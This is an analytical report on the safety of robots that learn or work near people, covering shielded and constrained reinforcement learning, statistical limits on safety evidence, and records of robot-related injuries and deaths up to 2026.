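Robots in homes and businesses mostly send their experience back to the developer. One example is Physical Intelligence, which makes general-purpose models for controlling robots. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's two-armed robots improved at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. The robots' model had first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then from further demonstrations of each task.

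The robots then practised in rounds, attempting the task with a policy that stayed fixed during each round. An operator watched some of the attempts and took over to correct mistakes. A second network then estimated how much each recorded action had helped or hindered the task. The developers used these estimates to label actions as good or bad, counted all human corrections as good, and retrained the policy on both the good and the bad actions. When the robot is working, the policy receives an instruction to produce good actions. Amin and colleagues started each round of retraining from the same original model, which they found useful for preventing drift.

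The reward subtracts one point for every time step and a large number for a failed attempt. This favours speed, and there is no term for people nearby. The reward covers some dangers indirectly, since spilling the coffee counts as a failure. Practice more than doubled completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. Much of the gain may come from fewer fumbles, but if the arms also move faster, any contact will involve more energy.

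According to Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a summary for general readers, the company's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory. The policies had finished training before these runs, so the runs are evidence that the robots worked reliably, not that they learned around residents or factory staff.

Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two customers that have gone further in using data from working sites. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack orders in warehouses across the United States. At both, remote operators step in when a robot gets into difficulty. Adding Weave's data to the underlying model's training reduced the robots' missed grasps by 42% and halved interventions per load. Adding Ultra's data increased the number of items packed per hour.

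The models learned these jobs by imitating examples, so the robots did not need to try risky movements to improve. They still made mistakes, and the corrections became new training data. One of Ultra's robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, and the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes. Neither company gives figures for how often customers or warehouse staff came within reach of a robot or into contact with one.

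Reinforcement learning has also reached production lines. The Robot Report describes a manufacturing pilot in which the robot maker AgiBot worked with Longcheer Technology to deploy a system called Real-World Reinforcement Learning. Judging by its name, the system learns on the line, but the pilot would count as learning among people only if the policy changed while workers were nearby. According to the same article, 1X Technologies has trained its NEO humanoid to do household chores by having people steer it remotely, which involves little or no trial and error.

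More robots may soon learn where they work. Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine want general navigation models to improve by themselves from experience on the job (*Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, 2025). In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune the company's models and run them on their own robots, so customers can retrain a robot without its manufacturer.

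### How much exploration was left?

Very little of the robots' behaviour was still random when they met people. The waste-sorting fleet had already practised for hundreds of thousands of episodes, and SELFI had trained on its 80 hours of recordings. Han and colleagues' robot had learned nothing beforehand, but a conventional controller did most of the driving at first. Peng and colleagues' delivery robot is the main exception, because it relied on a supervisor instead of prior training.

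These projects are therefore evidence about improving a robot that can already do most of its job. They are much weaker evidence about how an untrained robot would behave, and a developer couldn't use them to justify putting an untrained arm next to a worker. The robots that learned on the spot were also wheeled and could usually make themselves safe by stopping. None of the published accounts describes a humanoid, or an arm working within reach of a worker, that changed its policy from minute to minute.

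Choosing participants who knew the robot also reduced the risk in Han and colleagues' study. The researchers warn that their results don't cover people who stop to look at the robot or deliberately block its way, as a child might. Hirose and colleagues' robot encountered a more natural mix of people in the café, but only in one building.

### What the developers counted

The table shows which safety figures the developers published for robots that worked or learned around people.

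| Project | Interventions | Contacts while learning | Contacts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzog and colleagues | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Hirose and colleagues | Per lap | Not published | 0.20 per lap |
| Han and colleagues | Not published | Not published | Safety alerts only |
| Physical Intelligence (Weave and Ultra) | Relative change, or share of autonomy | Not published | Not published |

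Peng and colleagues' corridor study has similar gaps. Developers report interventions more often than contacts, perhaps because interventions cost them money, but the two measure different things. Weave's operators step in to make a fold presentable, so halving their interventions is weak evidence that the robot became safer.

The missing figures may already be in the logs. SELFI's training program penalized the robot for every bump, so it must have recorded when each one happened, although someone would have to check the video to tell bumps into people from bumps into chair legs. The waste-sorting robots stopped whenever the force at the wrist passed 7 newtons. Many of those stops would be harmless bumps against the bins, but researchers could use them to find the moments to review.

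Even with ethics review, a robot can learn in a public café without anyone outside the project receiving a record of whom it bumped into. Hirose and colleagues consulted their university's committee for the protection of human subjects, which decided that the study did not meet the federal definition of research with human subjects. In the United States, research that does meet the definition normally requires informed consent, and researchers have to report unexpected harm to the committee.

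A contact count also needs a measure of exposure, such as the number of hours that somebody was within two metres of the robot. Without one, a robot that worked all year in an empty building can look safer than one that spent an afternoon in a crowd. None of these projects publishes such a measure, and even running times can be unclear. Amin and colleagues describe 13 hours of continuous espresso making, while the company's summary gives 18 hours, from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night.

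We can't assume that the unpublished counts are zero. Hirose and colleagues did count contacts with people, and their best policy hit pedestrians three times in 15 laps, even though its training had ended and participants had instructions to give way.

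## Does a safe training run lead to a safe robot?

A robot can be dangerous after a training run without collisions, or careful after one with many, because the conditions change when it starts work. During training, the policy is still changing, it varies the robot's movements at random, and a shield or supervisor often limits what the robot can do. Once the robot is at work, the policy is usually fixed, the random variation is usually off, and the shield or supervisor may be gone.

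People who share a room with the robot in both periods face the combined risk. If a robot fails $F$ times in training and then fails with probability $p$ in each of $N$ attempts at its job, the expected number of failures is

$$H=F+Np.$$

A robot may train for a few hours and then work for years, so $p$ usually matters more than failures during training. But if a training failure could cripple somebody, a low $p$ afterwards doesn't make up for it.

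### Learning by breaking the limits

A robot trained without a safety shield can become safer by breaking the limits and learning from the result. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), soft actor-critic learned two tasks without a shield. Its running total of violations rose and then levelled off, so the policy was breaking the limits less often as training went on.

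The total number of accidents doesn't always level off during training. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to cross a simulated grid of slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. Without a shield, it ended up with a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. The scoring helps to explain how the reward could be reasonable despite the falls. If the program falls in a share $q$ of episodes and reaches the goal in the rest, its average reward is $1-2q$. At $q=0.05$ the average is 0.90, which looks like success on a graph of reward even though one attempt in 20 ends in the lava.

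On a second grid, the learner had to avoid an opponent on patrol. Without a shield, it never found a good way to do this, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily. Shielded learners did much better on both grids. The results are averages of five runs, and all the counts come from training, when the learners were still choosing their actions partly at random. The learned policies might have done better once they were fixed.

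In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated drone to hold its position, using several learning algorithms with and without a shield, and then tested the finished policies in 30 episodes. Three of the algorithms trained without a shield had violation rates between 0.94 and 0.96. A fourth, which chose from a short list of commands instead of a continuous range, had no violations, even though unshielded learners had broken the limits during training. The three unsafe policies had average rewards of −0.86 to −0.90, compared with −0.11 for the safe one, so they may have been unsafe mainly because they had never learned the task.

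Putting a cost budget into the training objective doesn't guarantee a safe robot either, since most of the constrained policies in Eckel and colleagues' simulated tests ended over budget.

### Taking the protection away

The best measurements of what happens when protection ends come from the simulated spacecraft of Turchetta and colleagues. In their main comparison, spacecraft that trained inside the narrow funnel failed once on average during training, then failed in 30.0% of unprotected landings. Over a larger set of runs, the landing failure rate was 23%. Spacecraft that trained in the wide funnel failed 3.4 times during training and in 17.6% of landings afterwards. Those that trained without protection failed 1,228.8 times during training and in 7.9% of landings afterwards.

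The formula for total failures shows how long the benefit of protected training lasts. The narrow funnel saved about 1,228 failures in training and cost 22.1 percentage points of reliability, so the spacecraft would lose the whole benefit after

$$N=\frac{1{,}228.8-1.0}{0.300-0.079}\approx 5{,}600$$

unprotected landings. The learned curriculum, which switched from the narrow funnel to the wide one, did much better. It led to 1.6 failures in training and 10.5% afterwards, so the break-even point is about 47,000 landings. Even that may be too pessimistic, because with noisy position sensors the curriculum students failed slightly less often than the unprotected ones, at 10.5% compared with 11.8%.

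The rescues were part of the problem because each one set the spacecraft's speed to zero, which never happens in a real landing. The narrow funnel also kept students out of large parts of the sky.

There seems to be no comparable measurement for a robot arm that trained beside a person and then worked with its shield off. Krasowski and colleagues left the shield on when they tested their shielded policies. In one experiment by Thumm and colleagues, though, the policy's inputs suggest that it would be unsafe without the shield. The policy received only four numbers: the distance to the target in each of three directions, and the distance from the gripper to the person's head. The inputs didn't include the position of the person's hands or the direction of the head. More training therefore couldn't have taught the policy to avoid the person's hands, and only the shield could keep the arm from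 hitting them.

### Keeping the same shield

A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the shield on permanently. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends training the policy with the same safety filter it will have when deployed, so that it learns how the filter behaves. This eliminated violations during training, improved the final performance of the policy and filter together, and reduced chattering, in which the filter makes rapid corrections back and forth. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows theoretically that training with a filter doesn't lower the performance the policy can eventually reach, provided the filter is valid and permissive enough. In its experiments, a valid filter allowed no violations on either task in five training runs.

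In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, every shielded drone policy also finished with no violations, but some relied on the shield far more than others. For policies trained with soft actor-critic, the shield still corrected about half of all steps after training when it used projection, and about 5% when it used random safe replacements. The policy trained with projection would probably be much more dangerous than the other if the shield failed.

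A policy can come to depend on the shield's corrections when the training program credits its original command with the result of the corrected one. Krasowski and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield stepped in. For one algorithm with projection, this cut the share of corrected steps in the final tests from 46% to 2%. For soft actor-critic with projection, the share fell only from 52% to 49%. Such penalties had also worked badly for Thumm and colleagues, so a developer has to measure this share for each new policy.

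A developer who keeps the shield also has to keep everything it relies on, including sensors as reliable as the laboratory's.

### Adding protection to a finished policy

A developer can also train without a shield and add one before the robot starts work. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that can be added to an existing policy without retraining it. At each control step, the filter searches for the joint accelerations closest to those the policy would produce, while respecting limits on joint position, speed and torque and keeping the robot's parts from hitting each other. On a humanoid, this takes about a third of a millisecond.

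They tested the filter on a Unitree H1 humanoid whose walking policy had already undergone a form of safe training. That training ended episodes at random when the robot broke a torque or joint position limit, which taught it to respect those limits. The table gives violations per second, summed over all joints, in runs of about a minute each.

| Limit | Simulation, policy alone | Real robot, policy alone | Real robot, with filter |
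|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Joint position | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Total | 3.14 | 10.04 | 0.80 |

The policy broke the torque limit about nine times a second on the real robot, even though its training had included that limit. The filter removed those violations but had little effect on joint speed. A second version of the filter, which tried to match the policy's accelerations instead of its torques, had 1.32 speed violations per second, more than the policy alone. Each version was tested for only a minute of walking, so these differences in speed violations could be due to chance.

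In simulation, the filter left no violations at all. On the real robot, it had to work with an imperfect model, since the manufacturer's figures for the robot's mass were wrong by more than 8 kg and the researchers could only partly correct them. The filter uses the barrier condition described earlier, in which $h$ is the room left before a limit and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the robot may use it up. If errors in the model can change a joint's acceleration by up to $\delta$, a robot that starts within its speed limit is only sure to satisfy

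$$h(t)\ \ge\ -\frac{\delta}{\kappa}.$$

With an error of 2 radians per second squared and $\kappa=20$ per second, a joint could exceed its speed limit by 0.1 radians per second. The filter then guarantees only that violations stay small, not that there are none.

Muraccioli and colleagues also made a simulated H1 walk fast in 200 trials per controller. With the policy alone, trials lasted a median of 2.59 seconds; 84% ended because a joint moved past its limit, and the rest because parts of the robot came too close together. With the better version of the filter, the median was 3.10 seconds, and every trial ended in a fall. The researchers describe these falls as physically admissible failures. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the joints, but a fall is far worse for someone standing next to the robot than a joint that turns a degree too far.

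On uneven ground, the filter sometimes found no movement that satisfied every limit. It then either damped the joints or used the original policy with capped torque, and the guarantee no longer applied.

None of these limits concerned contact with people. Mulkana and colleagues provide better evidence on such contact from real handovers, in which a shield added to the trained policy kept forces on the hand below 10 newtons.

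### Why the records differ

The H1's policy still walked on the real robot but broke the limits about three times as often as in simulation. Comparing rewards alone could miss this sim-to-real gap. Mestres and colleagues tried to narrow the gap for their humanoid by training it with random pushes, changes in friction, and errors in its joint sensors and centre of mass. The policy then ran on a real humanoid without retraining. They published violation rates for the simulated training but no counts for the hardware, so we can't tell how well the policy kept to the limits on the real robot.

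A small change in starting conditions can have the same effect as a change of robot. Muraccioli and colleagues started a robot arm from the manufacturer's default posture instead of the one used in training. Without the filter, the arm exceeded a joint limit and shut itself down, but the filter prevented this. A customer could easily make this kind of change without knowing that the policy had never been trained for it.

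People change the conditions even more. Many simulated workers and pedestrians follow recordings or fixed rules, whatever the robot does. If $x_t$ is the person's position and movement at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the robot's action, playing back a recording amounts to assuming

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)=P(x_{t+1}\mid x_t).$$

The robot's action is no longer included, so training can't teach the robot how its movements affect people. For example, it can't learn that a fast approach makes somebody flinch, or that a pause may encourage them to reach in.

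Training with a recorded person can make a robot either too cautious or too bold. In Thumm and Althoff's study, the recorded person sometimes walked into the stopped arm, so a policy trained this way may keep further back than it needs to. The person never leaned in to see what the arm was doing, so the policy may be too bold around someone who does. Because there was only one recording, the policy could also learn the timing of that person's movements, and a test with the same recording wouldn't reveal this.

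Simulated people who react can be worse if they are too polite. In Nagahisa and colleagues' tests, the pavement robot often collided with real people who didn't make way for it. There seems to be no similar experiment for robot arms at a worktable. Thumm and colleagues compared recorded and live people, but their arm followed a fixed movement and they were measuring productivity.

The missing reactions matter less for a shield based on reachable sets than for a constrained policy. The shield already allows for any reaction up to the top speed it assumes for people. The policy's expected cost is an average over the behaviour of the people it trained with, so a policy that meets its budget among recorded workers may exceed it among visitors or children.

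If the robot keeps learning at work, its policy can also drift away from the version that passed the tests. Something similar happened with the *Pong* program, where further learning kept overwriting what it had learned about its forbidden zone.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a robot breaks a limit with probability $p$ in each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean attempts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

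$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in the $3/n$ bound is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. After 300 clean episodes, a developer can rule out only violation rates above about 1%. For the 30 clean episodes in Krasowski and colleagues' drone tests, the bound is 9.5%. If one violation occurs in $n$ episodes, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

These bounds are far too weak to show that serious injuries are rare enough. Thumm and Althoff's shielded arm had no dangerous collisions in 6,000 episodes of training on each task. From that count alone, we could conclude only that the rate is below about one in 2,000. An arm that works 2,000 hours a year and makes an attempt every 20 seconds makes 360,000 attempts, so that rate would allow up to 180 dangerous collisions a year. However, the safety case for their arm is based on a proof rather than this count.

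Without such a proof, the operating time needed to show that a robot is safe quickly becomes impractical. A factory that wants to show its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per 1,000 robot-years would need 3,000 robot-years without a serious injury. That would take 100 robots 30 years.

All the trials must also come from the same policy. Hirose and colleagues' robot received a new version about once a minute while it learned. At 20 seconds per attempt, each version would complete three attempts, and three clean attempts rule out only failure rates above 63%. A long clean record in training is therefore weak evidence about the last version's safety, unless a shield or another fixed protection produced that record.

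Independence between tests is the hardest condition to meet. Mulkana and colleagues' 360 handovers would put an upper bound of about 0.8% on the rate of forces above 10 newtons if each handover were a separate test. But only 12 people took part. If one person in ten tends to push up against the gripper, a group of 12 has a 28% chance of including nobody who does.

Statisticians often make a rough correction for this by calculating an effective number of trials,

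$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per person or room, and $\rho$ measures how alike those trials are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 handovers per person and $\rho=0.2$, the 360 handovers count as about 53, and the bound rises from 0.8% to 5.5%. The value of $\rho$ here is only an example, since nobody has published one for these handovers.

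If every trial takes place in one room, $m$ equals $n$, and the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$. With $\rho=0.2$, a developer would learn no more about other rooms from ten years of operation without an incident in that room than from five independent trials. If the room has good lighting and no glass doors, more hours there won't show how the robot copes with poor lighting or glass doors. A developer learns more from a few trials in each of many rooms, with different people.

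### The four approaches side by side

The most useful study would count the same type of violation on the same physical robot, during and after learning, with people nearby. There seems to be no such study from 2025 or 2026. The table therefore combines evidence from different robots and definitions of a violation, so readers can't use its numbers to rank the approaches.

| Approach and study | Violations in training | Violations afterwards | Setting of the evidence | What must stay in place |
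|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning: Eckel and colleagues | About 100,000 or more unsafe steps per run | Over budget in 12 of 15 combinations of method and task | Simulation without people | Nothing by design, but a shield if every violation matters |
| Constrained learning: Mestres and colleagues | Fewer than with ordinary training | Unknown on the real robots | Trained in simulation, then ran on a real humanoid and drone | Unknown |
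| Constrained learning with a filter added later: Muraccioli and colleagues | Unknown | 10.04 per second without the filter, 0.80 with it | Real humanoid, limits on its own joints | The filter and a good model of the robot |
| Shielding: Thumm and Althoff | No dangerous collisions | Unknown with the shield off | Simulated person | The shield, reliable tracking of people, and tested brakes |
| Shielding: Krasowski and colleagues | None | None in 30 episodes with the shield on, unknown with it off | Simulated drone without people | The shield and a valid model of the drone |
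| Human supervision: Hirose and colleagues | Unknown | 3 collisions with pedestrians in 15 laps | Real robot with people | An operator, who stepped in about once every four laps |
| Safety curriculum: Turchetta and colleagues | 1.6 failures per student | 10.5% of landings | Simulated spacecraft without people | Nothing, because the protection ends with training |

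## What does the injury record of robots in use show?

Robots have injured and killed people at work for more than forty years, far longer than researchers have let robots learn near people. Most of the robots involved were industrial, and no official count records whether a robot had learned its movements. The counts therefore can't show how much harm learning robots have done, but they show which situations are dangerous.

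### Deaths and severe injuries at work

The first robot-related death in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979. An arm that fetched parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the victim for half an hour. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes this case and identifies 41 later deaths, about 1.6 a year. Of these, 32 were in manufacturing. In 78% of the cases, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power.

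The true number is probably higher. US injury statistics had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched short written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". The search would have missed a description that used "manipulator" instead.

More recent deaths are hard to count for the same reason. *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists fatal cases that match the word "robot". The latest is from February 2024, when a robot arm crushed an employee's chest. But the list also includes a person who died of natural causes in April 2023.

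US employers under federal enforcement must also tell OSHA when a work accident causes a hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Federal enforcement covers only about half of US workers. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022, about ten a year. Employers filed 9,034 severe-injury reports of all kinds in 2024, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). If the number of robot accidents has stayed about the same, they make up around one report in a thousand.

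Minor injuries are much more common. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical treatment and missed at most a week of work.

| Record | Cases | Stationary robots | Mobile robots | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 (Layne) | 41 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| US severe-injury reports, 2015–2022 (Sanders and colleagues) | 77 | 54 | 23 | 0 |
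| Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 (Suresh and colleagues) | 1,076 | 937 | 64 | 75 |

Many of the Ohio claims had little to do with how a robot moved. At least 202 involved a robot with its power off, and 222 were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts. A better control policy would have prevented few of these injuries.

Suresh and colleagues also classify 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot. Their category covers applications such as welding and material handling, and robots designed to work without a fence were rare in the early part of the period, so 76% is not the share of injuries that came from robots built to work beside people.

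### Inside the guarded area

A fence protects people only while they stay outside it. At least 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance. The descriptions specify the type of work for 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of the 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The descriptions mention maintenance in 8 of 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 16 of 22 in the second, but the later descriptions were also more detailed.

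South Korean figures are similar. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened during operation, but often when something had interrupted normal work. In a typical case, a worker removed a foreign object without stopping the robot properly.

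Someone resetting a learning robot is in much the same position as someone clearing a jam in a factory robot. But they may have to reach in hundreds of times in a single session, far more often than a factory would tolerate.

Some workers died because a machine that had stopped started again. Layne describes a laser-guided forklift that reactivated and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Another worker had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle. A robot waiting for a signal can look like one without power. Pausing the policy therefore isn't enough to make a reset safe, because a software error or a stray sensor signal could restart the arm while someone's hand is in the way.

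The accidents also support stricter contact limits for clamping than for free contact. In 25 of the 41 US deaths, equipment caught or compressed the victim, while only five deaths were classified as people being struck by an object or equipment. In South Korea, 52% of the accidents involved trapping or crushing, and 36% involved collisions. Hands and fingers were injured most often, at 31%.

Researchers disagree about what to fix. Lee, Shin and Lim attribute 237 of the 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area, and want risk assessments to cover the personal and psychological factors behind it. Sanders and colleagues focus more on equipment and call for guards and for collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. Their approach seems more promising for robots that need frequent resets, because if workers keep reaching into a machine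 without stopping it, the machine probably takes too long to stop and restart.

Workers' experience also matters. In Ohio, 98 of the claims came from temporary agency workers in manufacturing, who often don't know the workplace well and may have had little safety training. A robot whose policy changes every week could put even regular workers partly in the same position, because they can no longer rely on knowing how it moves.

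### Robots that move around

Mobile robots caused 30% of the severe accidents that Sanders and colleagues found, but only 6% of the Ohio claims. The Ohio data start in 2001, when fewer mobile robots were in use, which may explain part of the difference.

Mobile robots mainly broke people's legs and feet, while stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso. The policy in Thumm and Althoff's simulation received the positions of a person's head and wrists. A policy with the same inputs on a mobile robot couldn't learn to keep a wheel away from somebody's foot.

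A robot's safety switch can be somewhere dangerous to reach. An Ohio worker reached underneath an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, which covers accidents with newer types of robot, suggests that employers consider proximity warnings and a spotter to help the operator.

These statistics cover people at work, so they would not normally include a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot. There seems to be no official count of injuries from delivery robots on pavements. News reports are the main source for accidents involving the public, and they are more likely to cover accidents that somebody filmed.

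### Kicks at public shows

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a public show in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) reports that the robot was performing a roundhouse kick and was probably a G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, it was performing near children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. She criticised the staff for responding slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

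Nobody has established why the robot kicked the boy. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports the parents' claim that staff were controlling the robot. RT is a Russian state outlet, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed the claim. It is also unclear whether the robot was following a stored routine, whether its sensors detected the boy, and whether anyone could have stopped it in time.

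The kick appears to have been part of the robot's planned routine, but a child was in the way. There is no sign that the robot was learning during the show. A rope keeping the audience a few metres back would probably have protected the boy, while better training in how to kick would not.

A more serious accident happened in Hubei province. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an entry from late August, describes a Unitree humanoid that kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts demonstration at a science museum. She lost four teeth, and her family reached a settlement with the museum's operator. The OECD uses AI to write these summaries, so the details are less reliable than those of an official investigation.

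Nobody has published the speed of either kick. But if a robot's foot has an effective mass of 2 kg and moves at 3 m/s, it carries 9 joules, about 80 times the limit for a blunt blow to an adult's face. A humanoid performing martial arts needs to be far enough away that it can't reach anyone, because any kick fast enough for a performance would exceed the contact limits.

Robots can also injure people while dancing. In March 2026, a humanoid dancing in a shopping mall hit a child in the face with its arm, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). The robot didn't detect the child and continued its routine.

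OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes the case closest to robot training. The robot was copying a person's movements when it kicked an engineer. It may have copied the movement correctly without accounting for the person in front of it. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) describes a larger Unitree robot, the H1, that lunged at a visitor who had held out a hand to shake. The entry attributes this to a programming error or a sensor error, which would need very different remedies.

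In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the US humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The lawsuit concerns a potential danger and the company's response to a warning about it, so it adds no injuries to the record.

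In September 2026, Agility, another US company, responded to the risk by announcing Digit 5, a humanoid that stops or sits down when somebody comes too close. If its sensors are reliable, this could prevent accidents like the one in the shopping mall. For now, the claim that it is safe around people comes from Agility, which doesn't seem to have published how many hours the robot has spent near people or how often it has touched them.

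### Injuries per hour of what?

The five humanoid cases above happened over about 18 months. To tell whether that is a lot, we would need to know how much time humanoids spent close to people:

$$\text{injury rate}=\frac{\text{number of injuries}}{\text{robots}\times\text{hours each spent within reach of people}}.$$

Suppose 1,000 humanoids appeared at public events in that period. If each spent 100 hours within reach of the audience, five injuries would mean one per 20,000 hours. If organisers usually kept the audience back and each robot spent only five hours within reach, the rate would be one per 1,000 hours. Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between these estimates, and some injuries may have gone unreported.

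Sales figures are a poor measure of people's exposure to robots because they include robots in storage, in empty laboratories and behind fences. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, according to International Federation of Robotics data cited by Layne. Robot-related deaths in the US stayed at seven to nine in each five- or six-year period. These figures are weak evidence that each robot became less deadly, because the installation figures cover the whole world rather than just the US, and many of the new robots may have worked where people rarely went.

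The Ohio claims have the same weakness. They fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have contributed. But the researchers couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the companies. Even with those numbers, they wouldn't have known how many employees worked near a robot, or for how long.

Driverless-car companies disclose more. California has for years required companies that test these cars on public roads to report the miles they drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes both its crash record and its mileage, so readers can calculate its crash rate and compare it with human drivers' rate. After the fatal crash in Tempe, investigators could reconstruct what the car's sensors had detected in the last few seconds. There is no comparable public account of the Xinjiang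 kick.

Distance is less useful for a robot arm fixed to a table. The closest equivalent is the time someone spends within its reach, which some robots could record automatically. Thumm and Althoff's shield, for example, already has to track anyone nearby. A company could use the same data to publish hours of exposure without identifying anyone.

Those hours would make even an injury-free record informative. If a company reported 30,000 hours with people within reach and no injuries, the $3/n$ bound would put the injury rate below about one per 10,000 hours, provided the conditions were varied enough. Without the hours, a report of no injuries could mean that the robot was safe or that it was rarely near people.

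### What can accident records test?

Accident records are good evidence about which situations injure people and some evidence about guarding. Layne argues that the best way to prevent accidents with traditional industrial robots is to respect the guarded area and lock off the power before entering. The many deaths during maintenance fit this advice, since a robot without power can't start its next cycle.

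The Ohio claims can't show how much a cage reduces the risk of injury, because nobody knows how many people worked near robots with and without cages. Among the claims, 336 involved robots without a cage and 150 involved robots with one. This is what we would expect if cages work, but another 590 descriptions don't mention whether there was a cage.

Experiments can test a protection more directly by changing one thing at a time. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests by the German Aerospace Center in which a robot arm with tools such as a knife or screwdriver hit lamb tissue and artificial skin, both with and without collision detection. Without detection, the tools penetrated deep into the soft tissue.

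Accident records can't show whether one learning method is safer than another, because they don't say how the robot learned or whether it learned at all. Even if employers started reporting this, a comparison would take years. Suppose half of all robots had learned with one method and half with another, they all spent equal time near people, and one method halved the rate of severe injuries. The safer robots would then cause a third of the injuries instead of half. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

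$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}+0.84\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}}{\tfrac12-\tfrac13}\right)^2\approx 68$$

severe injuries in total. With around ten severe robot accidents a year in the federal reports, that would take about seven years, even if every robot in those workplaces were a learning one.

Researchers can compare methods much faster by counting contacts than by counting injuries, because most contacts don't injure anyone. Hirose and colleagues found a wide gap in collisions between SELFI and residual learning after only 15 laps with each method.
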